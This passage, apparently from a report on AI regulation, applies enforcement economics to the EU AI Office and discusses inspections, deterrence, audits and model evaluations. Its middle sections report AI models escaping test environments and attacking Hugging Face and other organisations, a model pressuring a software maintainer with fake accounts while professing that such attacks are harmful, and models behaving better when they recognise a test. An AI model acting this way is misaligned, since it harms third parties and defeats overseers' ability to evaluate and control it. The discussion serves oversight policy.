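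| | Ordinary group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each year | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | €50,000 | €300,000 (the cap) |
| What an inspection can lead to | A violator moves to the watched group | A firm that complied has a 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group |

Compliance costs each firm €200,000 a year. Even in the watched group, the expected fine is only €150,000 (a 50% chance of a €300,000 fine), so a firm that looked only one year ahead would break the rule.

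A firm that thinks further ahead also considers its chance of leaving the watched group. If it complies, it has a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning to the ordinary group, where its expected future costs are about €277,000 lower. If the firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that chance is worth about €112,000 (0.9 × 0.45 × €277,000). Compliance costs only €50,000 more than the expected fine, so the firm complies until it returns to the ordinary group.

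Once back in the ordinary group, the firm breaks the rule again until an inspector catches it. Over many years, it is in the watched group, and so complies, about 31% of the time. The regulator inspects an average of 29% of firms a year. If it spread those inspections evenly and always imposed the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about €88,000 and no firm would comply. Using two groups gets the regulator more compliance from the same capped fine and number of inspections, an effect economists call leverage.

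Firms in the watched group need a realistic chance of leaving it. If passing an inspection gives a firm only a 10% chance of leaving, it does better to keep violating the rules and paying fines.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make these choices. In the watched group, the students broke the rule 37% of the time when the chance of return was 90% and 49% of the time when it was 10%. The model predicts 0% and 100%, respectively. Leverage therefore seems to work, but much less strongly than in theory, at least among students playing for about $13.

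Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, criticizes Harrington's model on theoretical grounds because its results rely heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold without these assumptions. An AI regulator would have trouble estimating what it costs a developer to test an AI model properly, and the cost probably differs a great deal between developers.

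In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), Heyes and Rickman suggest another explanation for the puzzle, which is that an agency may tolerate violations in one area to get compliance in another. Suppose a firm would have to spend €15 million to meet each of two duties, and the fine for neglecting either is €10 million. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm ignores both duties and pays €20 million in fines. If the agency offers to overlook one duty in exchange for compliance with the other, the firm accepts, because complying costs €15 million instead of €20 million in fines. But the same offer would reduce compliance at a firm that could meet each duty for €8 million, because that firm would otherwise have met both.

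Heyes notes that outsiders can weaken leverage and dealing. Both depend on treating some violators leniently, and those firms have less to gain from cooperating if private groups sue them. A legal duty to act on every complaint could have the same effect, because the regulator would have to pursue a firm in the ordinary group that drew a complaint as if it were in the watched group.

There is some evidence that regulators do use past violations in this way. Cason and Gangadharan cite research on American paper mills that faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a violation. Texas also links plants with the same owner, so a violation at one leads to more scrutiny of the others. A study co-written by Vreugdenhil estimates that this works substantially better than untargeted enforcement.

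For AI, the Texan version is probably more useful than Harrington's. If a vendor's screening tool discriminates, the regulator could inspect the vendor's other products next. Under Harrington's version, firms in the ordinary group will break the rules most of the time, which may be tolerable for late paperwork but not for skipped safety tests on the most capable models.

### Deterrence that lasts after a case and then fades

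Firms rarely know how many inspectors are working on their industry, so they guess from past cases. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman used the term "residual deterrence" for a fall in offending that continues after intensive enforcement has ended. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains how this could happen even if firms and officials are entirely rational.

In one model, a regulator must pay a start-up cost each time it resumes inspections. For example, when the US Federal Trade Commission began pursuing large companies over privacy, it needed a new forensics laboratory, experts and equipment. A conviction shows firms that the regulator has already paid this cost. They then break the rules less, because they expect the regulator to keep inspecting for a while to avoid paying the cost again later. If no further convictions follow, they gradually conclude that inspections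 have probably stopped.

Suppose that after a case, AI developers think there is a 60% chance that the regulator is still investigating their industry. They think an active regulator would have a 20% chance of announcing a new case in any given quarter. After a year without an announcement, their estimate of the chance that the regulator is still investigating falls to 38%. Violations then become more common again, whether or not it is.

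Dilmé and Garrett find that when a regulator's start-up costs are higher, the deterrent effect of a conviction lasts longer, but firms eventually return to a higher level of offending, and average offending can rise in the long run. A regulator would therefore usually do better to keep these costs low, for example by maintaining testing equipment and retaining a few experts between cases.

A simpler possible explanation for the pattern is that people give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of British soldiers in the First World War, which found that executions for desertion slightly reduced later desertions even though the risk of execution had not risen. Under either explanation, deterrence fades unless the regulator brings new cases.

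### Fines against American paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured how fining one mill affected its neighbours, using data on 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their water pollution every month, so the data included violations whether or not an inspector had visited.

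The authorities imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for these violations in nine years. In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in the same state. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, though that estimate is less certain. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, so nearly all of the effect came from what mills learned about the regulator.

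These percentages apply to a fairly small number of violations. An authority oversaw about nine mills on average, and roughly 2% of mills were in violation in a given month. Ten mills would therefore have about 2.4 violations a year, and one fine would prevent about 1.5 of them in the first year. That is still a good result for a $48,000 fine, though the authority also had to prove its case.

Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine. An additional inspection reduced violations less than an additional fine did, but the authorities already inspected each mill about once a year and needed evidence before they could fine anyone. Whether the authorities issued a fine seemed to matter much more than its size, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about a further 1%.

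The estimate of 64% may be too high because authorities did not time fines at random. A state might issue a fine when it is becoming stricter in other ways, or after an unusually bad period that would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward controlled for differences between states and for changes over time, and found no sign that mills were hiding violations. But with so few fines, a handful of unusual cases could have influenced the result.

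### Press releases about workplace safety

Publicity can spread the effect of a case to firms that would not otherwise have heard of it. In 2009 OSHA adopted a common rule for announcing serious violations. If the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the agency sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. It didn't make the threshold public.

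A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but usually only the first would appear in a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to estimate how publicity affects other workplaces in the same industry. After a press release, violations at similar workplaces within about three miles fell by 73%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). By comparison, an inspection typically reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. Johnson's 2017 draft also reports fewer inspections prompted by serious accidents at nearby workplaces, which suggests that the improvement went beyond paperwork.

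Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. At about $3,400 each, those inspections would cost roughly $714,000. The number depends a lot on the method, and the 2017 draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40, but even 40 inspections would take far more work than writing a press release.

Publicity makes OSHA's inspections more valuable but can't replace them, because each press release described violations that an inspector had found and penalties that the agency had imposed.

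The effect also depended on unions, as workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers mainly feared what their workers would do with the information. A regulator that publicises bias in a screening tool may similarly need customers or employees who care enough to pressure the seller.

### Are AI developers like paper mills?

| | Paper mills | Workplaces under OSHA | Developers of the most capable AI models |
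|---|---|---|---|
| Number | About nine per authority | About 8 million | Perhaps ten |
| How officials could see violations | Monthly pollution reports | Inspections, complaints and accidents | Documents, tests and tips |
| Public attention | Low | Low without a press release | Very high |
| Wealth and fines | Large plants, average fine $48,000 | Firms of every size, penalties above about $40,000 for a press release | Very wealthy companies, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

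The paper mills are closer in number to AI developers, and companies in a small group can easily follow everything their regulator does. The comparison is poor for detection, though, because a mill knew that its monthly reports would reveal a violation. A developer that skips a safety test may think nobody will find out, even after seeing a rival fined for the same thing.

AI developers' wealth could make the effect smaller or larger. A $48,000 fine would be trivial for a leading developer, but the AI Act allows much larger fines. Publicity from the regulator might add less than it did for OSHA, because the press would report any case against a well-known developer anyway. The Ugandan firms also differ from AI developers because the tax authority could already see that their reports did not match.

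These measurements are more relevant to the thousands of firms that use or sell ordinary AI tools. Most of these firms, like most workplaces under OSHA, will never be inspected. An AI regulator could send details of a case about a hiring tool to publications for human resources managers. This might take 20 hours of staff time. General deterrence is less important for ten leading developers because the regulator can visit them all.

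The evidence indicates that a penalty can change the behaviour of firms that didn't receive it, and that publicity can increase this effect. But nobody has measured general deterrence among AI companies, so it would be wrong to expect a reduction of 64% or 73%.

### How much the first cases matter

Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The AI Office gained its power to fine in August 2026, so that period ends by early February 2027. SaferAI and other organisations had urged the Commission to use its new powers confidently, and Touzet wanted that message on record before the first decisions.

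Early cases probably have more influence than later ones. Suppose developers have seen a regulator handle ten violations and impose one fine. They might estimate the chance of a fine at 10%. If the regulator also fines the next violator, their estimate rises to 18% (2 out of 11). After a hundred violations and ten fines, one more fine would raise the estimate only to 11%.

Dilmé and Garrett also describe how low expectations can persist. If officials care only about preventing violations, and nobody expects a conviction to change firms' behaviour, officials have no reason to inspect. An office that starts out inactive could therefore stay inactive.

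Among the paper mills, the estimated effect of a fine fell by more than half in the second year, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that a regulator's first six months fix firms' expectations for years. One impressive case in January 2027 followed by two years without another would probably deter very little by 2029. A regulator that starts slowly can also recover, since firms would revise their expectations once it began to impose fines. Several solid cases over two years are probably better than one hurried case before February.

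Haste also increases the risk of losing in court. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, point out that after a series of rulings in favour of firms, each hour of a regulator's work is less effective at producing fines. Large fines give firms a strong reason to fight. If a provider faces a fine of €600 million, each percentage point its lawyers take off the chance of paying saves it an expected €6 million. Heyes quotes a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency as saying that firms contested four out of five of its decisions in court.

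The AI Office might have to choose between an easy case about missing documents and an ambitious one about inadequate risk assessment. Suppose winning the easy case would lead two other developers to become more careful, winning the ambitious case would lead six to do so, and losing either would lead four to become less careful. If the office has a 90% chance of winning the easy case, the expected net gain is 1.4 developers (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4). The ambitious case has a higher expected gain only if the chance of winning it is above 54%.

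Political retaliation is harder to quantify. Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that sanctions place a significant indirect burden on regulators through pressure from industry, communities and politicians. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading developers are American, so the AI Office can hardly avoid this risk by choosing its cases carefully. Opening a case and dropping it under pressure would probably be worse than waiting, because other companies would learn that political support protects them.

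An early fine could also lead companies to disclose less. Heyes describes research showing that harsh penalties for a violation can discourage firms from reporting it, which may delay repairs. For example, an oil tanker captain who expects a ruinous fine for a spill may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces it to the ship. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI publicly called it an unprecedented security incident. If the AI Office based its first fine mainly on a developer's own account of such an incident, other developers might say less about theirs.

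The office can reduce this danger by penalising concealment more heavily than promptly reported incidents. A developer that falsified or withheld its safety records would therefore make a better first case than one that reported a failure. The duty to keep such records is also fairly clear, and the office could prove most of the case from documents.

The choice of company matters because a case deters other firms only if they believe they could be next. The AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. A first case against Meta might lead the signatories to think they are safe. A case based on a duty that applies to every provider would be harder for them to dismiss, particularly if the office announced that it would check the same records at every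 other provider.

When the office closes a case, it should publish what the company did wrong and what would have been enough to comply. OSHA's press releases described specific violations, so a manager who read about missing guardrails could check their own site for the same problem. If the office publishes only the size of a fine, other AI developers may hire more lawyers instead of testers.

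## Testing AI models as a form of inspection

Testing a model is the closest thing an AI regulator has to inspecting a factory. A developer's records can show that it ran a safety test, but not whether the test was any good. To find that out, the regulator has to test the model or get someone else to do it.

### How a government evaluation works

Evaluators first need access to the model. The US centre gets it through voluntary agreements with developers, which cover testing before and after release. According to NIST, the agreements also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. The AI Office can require access. Pisonero Hernández reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026.

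If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can download and test the model without asking permission. NIST lists recent US assessments of three such models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and also published its weights, so the US centre could examine it without Z.ai's cooperation. But a regulator can't learn from the weights what tests the developer ran or how it monitors its customers.

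The evaluators then choose which risks to test, usually based on how much harm the model could do and whether a test could measure the risk. A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack is fairly easy to test because staff can build a simulated company network, hide a file on one of its computers, and see how close the model gets to reaching it. It is much harder to test whether a model could gradually distort public opinion.

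Building a test takes specialist knowledge. For biological weapons, a common approach is to measure "uplift", or how much better people do with the model's help than without it. The US centre has published draft guidance on measuring uplift and is taking comments until February 2027. Suppose 30 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model and 30 attempt it with only a search engine. If 12 succeed with the model and six without it, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be from zero to more than 40. A more precise estimate would need several hundred volunteers.

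Running a test once is seldom enough, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 25%. A hundred failures out of a hundred would lower that limit to about 3%. Staff also have to give the model good tools and enough time, or they will measure their own lack of skill instead of the model's ability. Testing with the safeguards in place shows what an ordinary user could do, while testing with them removed shows what could happen if someone stole the model or got around the safeguards.

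Evaluations differ most from inspections in how staff interpret the results. An inspector who finds a machine without a guard has found a violation, but a model that completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks may not break any rule. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks, so a result is most useful when staff can compare it with the developer's own assessment. If the developer reports a success rate of 5% and the regulator measures 30%, the regulator has evidence that the risk assessment was poor.

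Evaluators who find a weakness normally tell the developer first, so that it can fix the problem before others exploit it. The British institute cannot order a fix, but the AI Office can. Either way, someone should test the model again afterward. Evaluators publish their findings last, if at all, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. The US centre's results can also be classified or politically unwelcome.

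The British institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a test it ran in July on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so an evaluator who only asked about its values would have been misled.

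### What an evaluation costs

There are few public figures for the cost of a single evaluation, but the US centre's totals allow a rough estimate. It completed more than 40 evaluations in a little over two years on about $10 million a year, so each cost it at most about $500,000 on average. If 30 people had worked only on evaluations for two years, at 1,500 hours a year each, the average would be about 2,250 hours. The true averages are probably well below both figures because the centre also writes standards and guidance. But some of the evaluations may have been quick checks, and a thorough evaluation of a new model could cost more than the average.

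How long an evaluation takes is even less certain. The British institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but its staff may have had access for weeks before that.

Computing can be a large part of the cost. Suppose staff run each of 40 tasks 25 times, at $50 per attempt. The 1,000 attempts cost $50,000. If more capable models work on each task for longer and an attempt costs $500, the total is $500,000. A regulator with ample money but few staff might still find this a good use of its budget, because the attempts can run overnight without taking a thousand hours of staff time.

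Building the test probably takes more hours than any other step. If a test takes 1,000 hours to build and 50 hours to run on each model, testing one model takes 1,050 hours, but testing 20 takes an average of 100 hours each. Inspecting more factories doesn't reduce the average time per factory nearly as much.

### How testing a model differs from inspecting a factory

Factory inspectors choose among thousands of sites that change slowly. Only a few dozen companies develop general-purpose models, but each may release several versions a year. If ten leading developers each release four, the example body would have 40 versions to test. At the hours per test given above, building three tests would take 3,000 hours and running them on every version would take 6,000. The total of 9,000 hours is 17% of the body's staff hours for the year.

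The tests would also go out of date. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the British institute found in controlled cybersecurity tests that the length of tasks models can complete without help was doubling over months rather than years. If that length doubles every five months, a model that can manage one-hour tasks today will manage eight-hour tasks in 15 months. Evaluators would then learn little about the model's limits from a test whose hardest task takes a skilled person eight hours. If the example body had to replace all three tests twice a year, its total would rise to 12,000 hours.

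Testing has to come early because the worst harm may arrive before any complaint. A dangerous factory machine usually causes minor accidents before a serious one, and workers can see the danger, but a dangerous AI model may give no such warning.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a clean result less reassuring.

Developers can prepare for a test they know is coming, as local officials did for air quality readings. A regulator can announce which risks it will test, but it should keep the tasks secret and change some of them each time.

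### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In summer 2026, AI agents at several developers entered outside systems during tests. These incidents are good evidence of how people find out about problems inside an AI company.

In the best-documented case, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

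| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are exploiting a flaw to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises a second alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 11 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they are |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on another system and starts revoking stolen credentials |
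| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the credentials and realises that its own models were responsible |

The first two dates come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the attack date comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The rest comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Willison also reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI wrote to ask whether it had also been affected.

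Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI needed nine days to connect it to its own test. By then, about seven weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw models reaching the internet. The Next Web reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, it was monitoring its customers more closely than its own experiments. The company now plans stronger network protections, better monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central process for responding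 to incidents.

It is less clear how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came late or didn't reach Parliament.

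### What brought the other incidents to light

Anthropic's incidents became public because the company disclosed them. At the end of July it announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and by 9 September it had disclosed four incidents. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

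| Incident | What brought it to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's | Nine days from attack to identifying the source |
| Anthropic's models enter outside organisations | Anthropic's disclosures | Announced from late July to early September |
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project | The British institute, whose own test it was | A July test, with a full analysis in October |

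In these accounts, no incident came to light through a complaint to a regulator. A government test both caused and revealed the third incident, so a regulator that runs such tests needs the same protections as a developer. The developers' disclosures and the government's test would have been little use to Hugging Face, which had to detect and stop the attack while it was happening.

These cases show how known incidents came to light, but not how many others went unnoticed. Members of the AI Office's scientific panel raised the same concern when they met Virkkunen in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. They also thought leading developers' cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate.

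Outsiders have started to count incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded more than 300 cases of AI acting out of control in July and about 1,600 in the year to the end of August, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Many of these are presumably far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. If each case took an hour, one person at the example body could triage all 1,600 in about a working year, and would probably learn of some incidents that no developer had reported.

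### The AI Office's first information requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies around the world received one. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

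The questions varied between companies. Euractiv reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data, or hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright. These requests were proactive, since the office could see for itself that the documents were missing.

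Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, writes Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that only some of the most advanced developers received the security questions, because the office already had a close dialogue with others. The office wanted to know

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
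- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

These questions came a few weeks after the incidents, which probably influenced them, but they would have been reasonable in any year. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That question is hard to explain without the summer's events.

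The office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and it later asked both companies about the incidents themselves. Press reports date these requests to October, but the topics Virkkunen listed that month closely match the August questions, so some reports may describe the same letters. The later questions are more specific. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

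Under the definitions used here, the questions about specific incidents were reactive because they followed disclosures about the two companies. The general security questions were proactive for a developer that had reported nothing.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or delay until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

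### Does the AI Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

A formal case would face an immediate legal objection, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of AI models before a company puts them on the market. MLex (2026) explains that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems.

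Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Küsters similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules.

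A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

There are other arguments that the Act applies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that the Act covers systems that a company deploys internally or whose output people use in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

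Whether each model had been released may matter too. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* identifies one as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If a model was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for pre-release work.

Scannell's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the text, but it would have the awkward result that a developer faces weaker oversight while testing its most dangerous new model than when selling an older one. Legislators could fix this by amending the Act. Until they do or a court decides, the AI Office would face less legal risk by relying on duties that apply to models already on sale.

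### What a written request can and can't check

A written request saves staff hours because the company does most of the work. If the example body spends 100 hours writing a questionnaire and 15 hours reading each of 30 replies, it uses 550 hours, about 1% of its staff time for the year. Visiting all 30 companies at 200 hours each would take 6,000 hours.

Staff can also compare the answers. If nine out of ten developers keep a new model off the internet during testing, the tenth is an obvious choice for a visit. A request shows a company that the regulator is paying attention, and may prompt the company to fix a problem before having to describe it.

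Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a first request for information, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading information, but the regulator has to discover that an answer is false before it can fine the company for it.

A truthful answer can also hide the problem. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in early July whether it monitored its test environments, the company could truthfully have said yes, because its tool had raised an alert on 27 June. The weakness was in how staff responded to the alert, which a general description of the monitoring system might never have revealed. The regulator would have done better to ask for every alert from the previous two months and the decision taken on each.

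Norway's self-audits missed many violations that visits would have found, and AI developers have much more at stake than most importers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about evaluation results and the computing power they use.

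A small regulator could sensibly send the same questions to every developer, then check two or three of the replies in person. It should choose some of those replies at random, or companies will learn which answers avoid a visit.

### Extra capacity from outside experts

The AI Office can already draw on people it doesn't employ. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts who serve for renewable terms of two years, according to the European Commission. They issue alerts and advise on evaluation methods. The panel includes people from the United States, Canada and China, whom the Commission couldn't hire as ordinary staff.

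If each expert gave 50 hours a year, the panel would add 3,000 hours, equal to two full-time staff at the example body. That is useful for reviewing a difficult test, but not enough to run evaluations all year. Most of the experts have other jobs, and a regulator can't call on all of them when an incident happens.

The Commission is also building some testing capacity of its own. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announces a secure platform for testing AI, due by the end of 2026. Its main purpose is to find out how hospitals, banks and other critical services can safely use AI for cybersecurity, but some of the tests could probably also help police developers.

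Outside auditors could add far more hours of work. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how two independent research firms published reports on the attack on the same day as OpenAI. A regulator could read such reports in a few days instead of spending months on its own investigation. But it would need to know how much the developer had let the firms see, and who had paid them.

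### The audit experiment in Gujarat

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested what happens when a regulator removes that dependence. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have annual environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was well above the limit.

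The researchers changed how audits worked for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays and checks them. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made the changes together. The auditors were also measuring things like the amount of dust leaving a chimney, which a second person can measure again. By contrast, two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are "appropriate".

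All three changes would be possible for AI. A regulator could charge developers a fee, put the money in a common fund, and randomly assign each developer an auditor from an approved list. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can evaluate the most capable models, and some of them already work for the developers.

Repeating some of an auditor's checks would take less staff time than running full evaluations. Suppose an auditor reports 20 findings about a developer and four of them are false. If staff repeat the checks behind five findings chosen at random, they have a 72% chance of catching at least one false finding. At 20 hours per check, five checks for each of ten developers would take 1,000 hours, less than 2% of the example body's staff time for the year. The auditors would do the rest of the work, although staff would still need time to approve auditors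 and handle disputes.

### Auditors for six American companies

Outside audits are about to become more common. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

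These commitments are voluntary, and companies that hire their own auditors will have much the same relationship with them as the Gujarat plants had with theirs under the old system. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, since employers choose who audits their screening tools. An auditor hired in December will also have to start work before the minimum standards exist.

The audits could still be useful to a regulator as a source of leads. An auditor inside a developer may see alerts, test logs and decisions that an official would need months to obtain. The AI Office already has the power to request documents, so it could ask for the full audit reports, including drafts that the developer saw. Staff could then first investigate any criticism that appeared in a draft but not in the final report.

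## Dividing staff hours between complaints and inspections: a worked example

A regulator with a fixed number of hours should spend each one where it prevents the most harm. If another hour of model evaluation would prevent more harm than another hour on complaints, the regulator should move an hour from complaints to evaluation, and keep moving hours until the two yields are equal. The harm prevented includes harm at other firms that change their conduct because they heard about the case. For any piece of work,

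yield per hour = chance of success × (harm prevented at the firm + harm prevented at other firms) ÷ hours

Staff have to measure their work on complaints and inspections in the same unit, such as the harm done when a screening tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant. The figures in this table are invented and leave out other firms for now.

| | Complaint investigation | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
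| Hours | 80 | 1,500 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 20% |
| Harm prevented by a success | 10 units | 400 units |
| Harm prevented per hour | 0.0375 units | 0.053 units |

The evaluation takes almost 19 times as long as a complaint investigation and finds no serious problem four times out of five, but on average it prevents about 40% more harm per hour. If the example body moves 1,500 hours from complaint investigations to one more evaluation, it prevents about 56 fewer units of harm through complaints and an expected 80 more through the evaluation. Evaluation prevents more harm per hour unless its chance of finding a serious problem falls below about 14%.

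### Why the next hour matters and the average doesn't

If staff triage well, they investigate the most promising complaints first, so each further investigation tends to achieve less. The same is true of evaluations if staff begin with the most dangerous models. The next table divides both kinds of work into blocks of 6,000 hours, enough for 75 complaint investigations or four evaluations. These figures are also invented.

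| Block of 6,000 hours | Harm prevented by complaint investigations | Harm prevented by evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 units | 600 units |
| Second | 450 units | 320 units |
| Third | 225 units | 120 units |
| Fourth | 75 units | 60 units |

With 24,000 hours for the two activities, the regulator does best by spending two blocks of hours on each, which would prevent 2,270 units. Spending all the hours on complaints would prevent 1,650 units, and spending them all on evaluations would prevent 1,100.

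At the best division of hours, complaint work prevents an average of 0.113 units per hour and evaluation prevents 0.077. Moving another block of hours to complaints would still lower the total, because the third block of complaints would prevent only 225 units and the regulator would have to give up an evaluation block worth 320. A manager who compared only the averages would make this mistake, because the complaint average includes the excellent complaints that staff would investigate anyway.

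The next hour can also yield much more than the average hour. Once staff have built a test, running it on one more model might take only 50 hours, so even a 1% chance of preventing 400 units makes another run worth 0.08 units per hour.

### Which input decides the answer

| Change to the first comparison | Complaint, units per hour | Evaluation, units per hour | Better use of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
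| None | 0.0375 | 0.053 | Evaluation |
| Evaluation succeeds 14% of the time | 0.0375 | 0.037 | About equal |
| Evaluation succeeds 10% of the time | 0.0375 | 0.027 | Complaint |
| Evaluation takes 2,250 hours | 0.0375 | 0.036 | Complaint, narrowly |
| Successful evaluation prevents 200 units | 0.0375 | 0.027 | Complaint |
| Successful evaluation prevents 4,000 units | 0.0375 | 0.533 | Evaluation |
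| Complaint investigation succeeds 45% of the time | 0.056 | 0.053 | Complaint, narrowly |
| Complaint investigation takes 29 hours | 0.103 | 0.053 | Complaint |
| Successful complaint investigation also prevents 100 units at other firms | 0.413 | 0.053 | Complaint |

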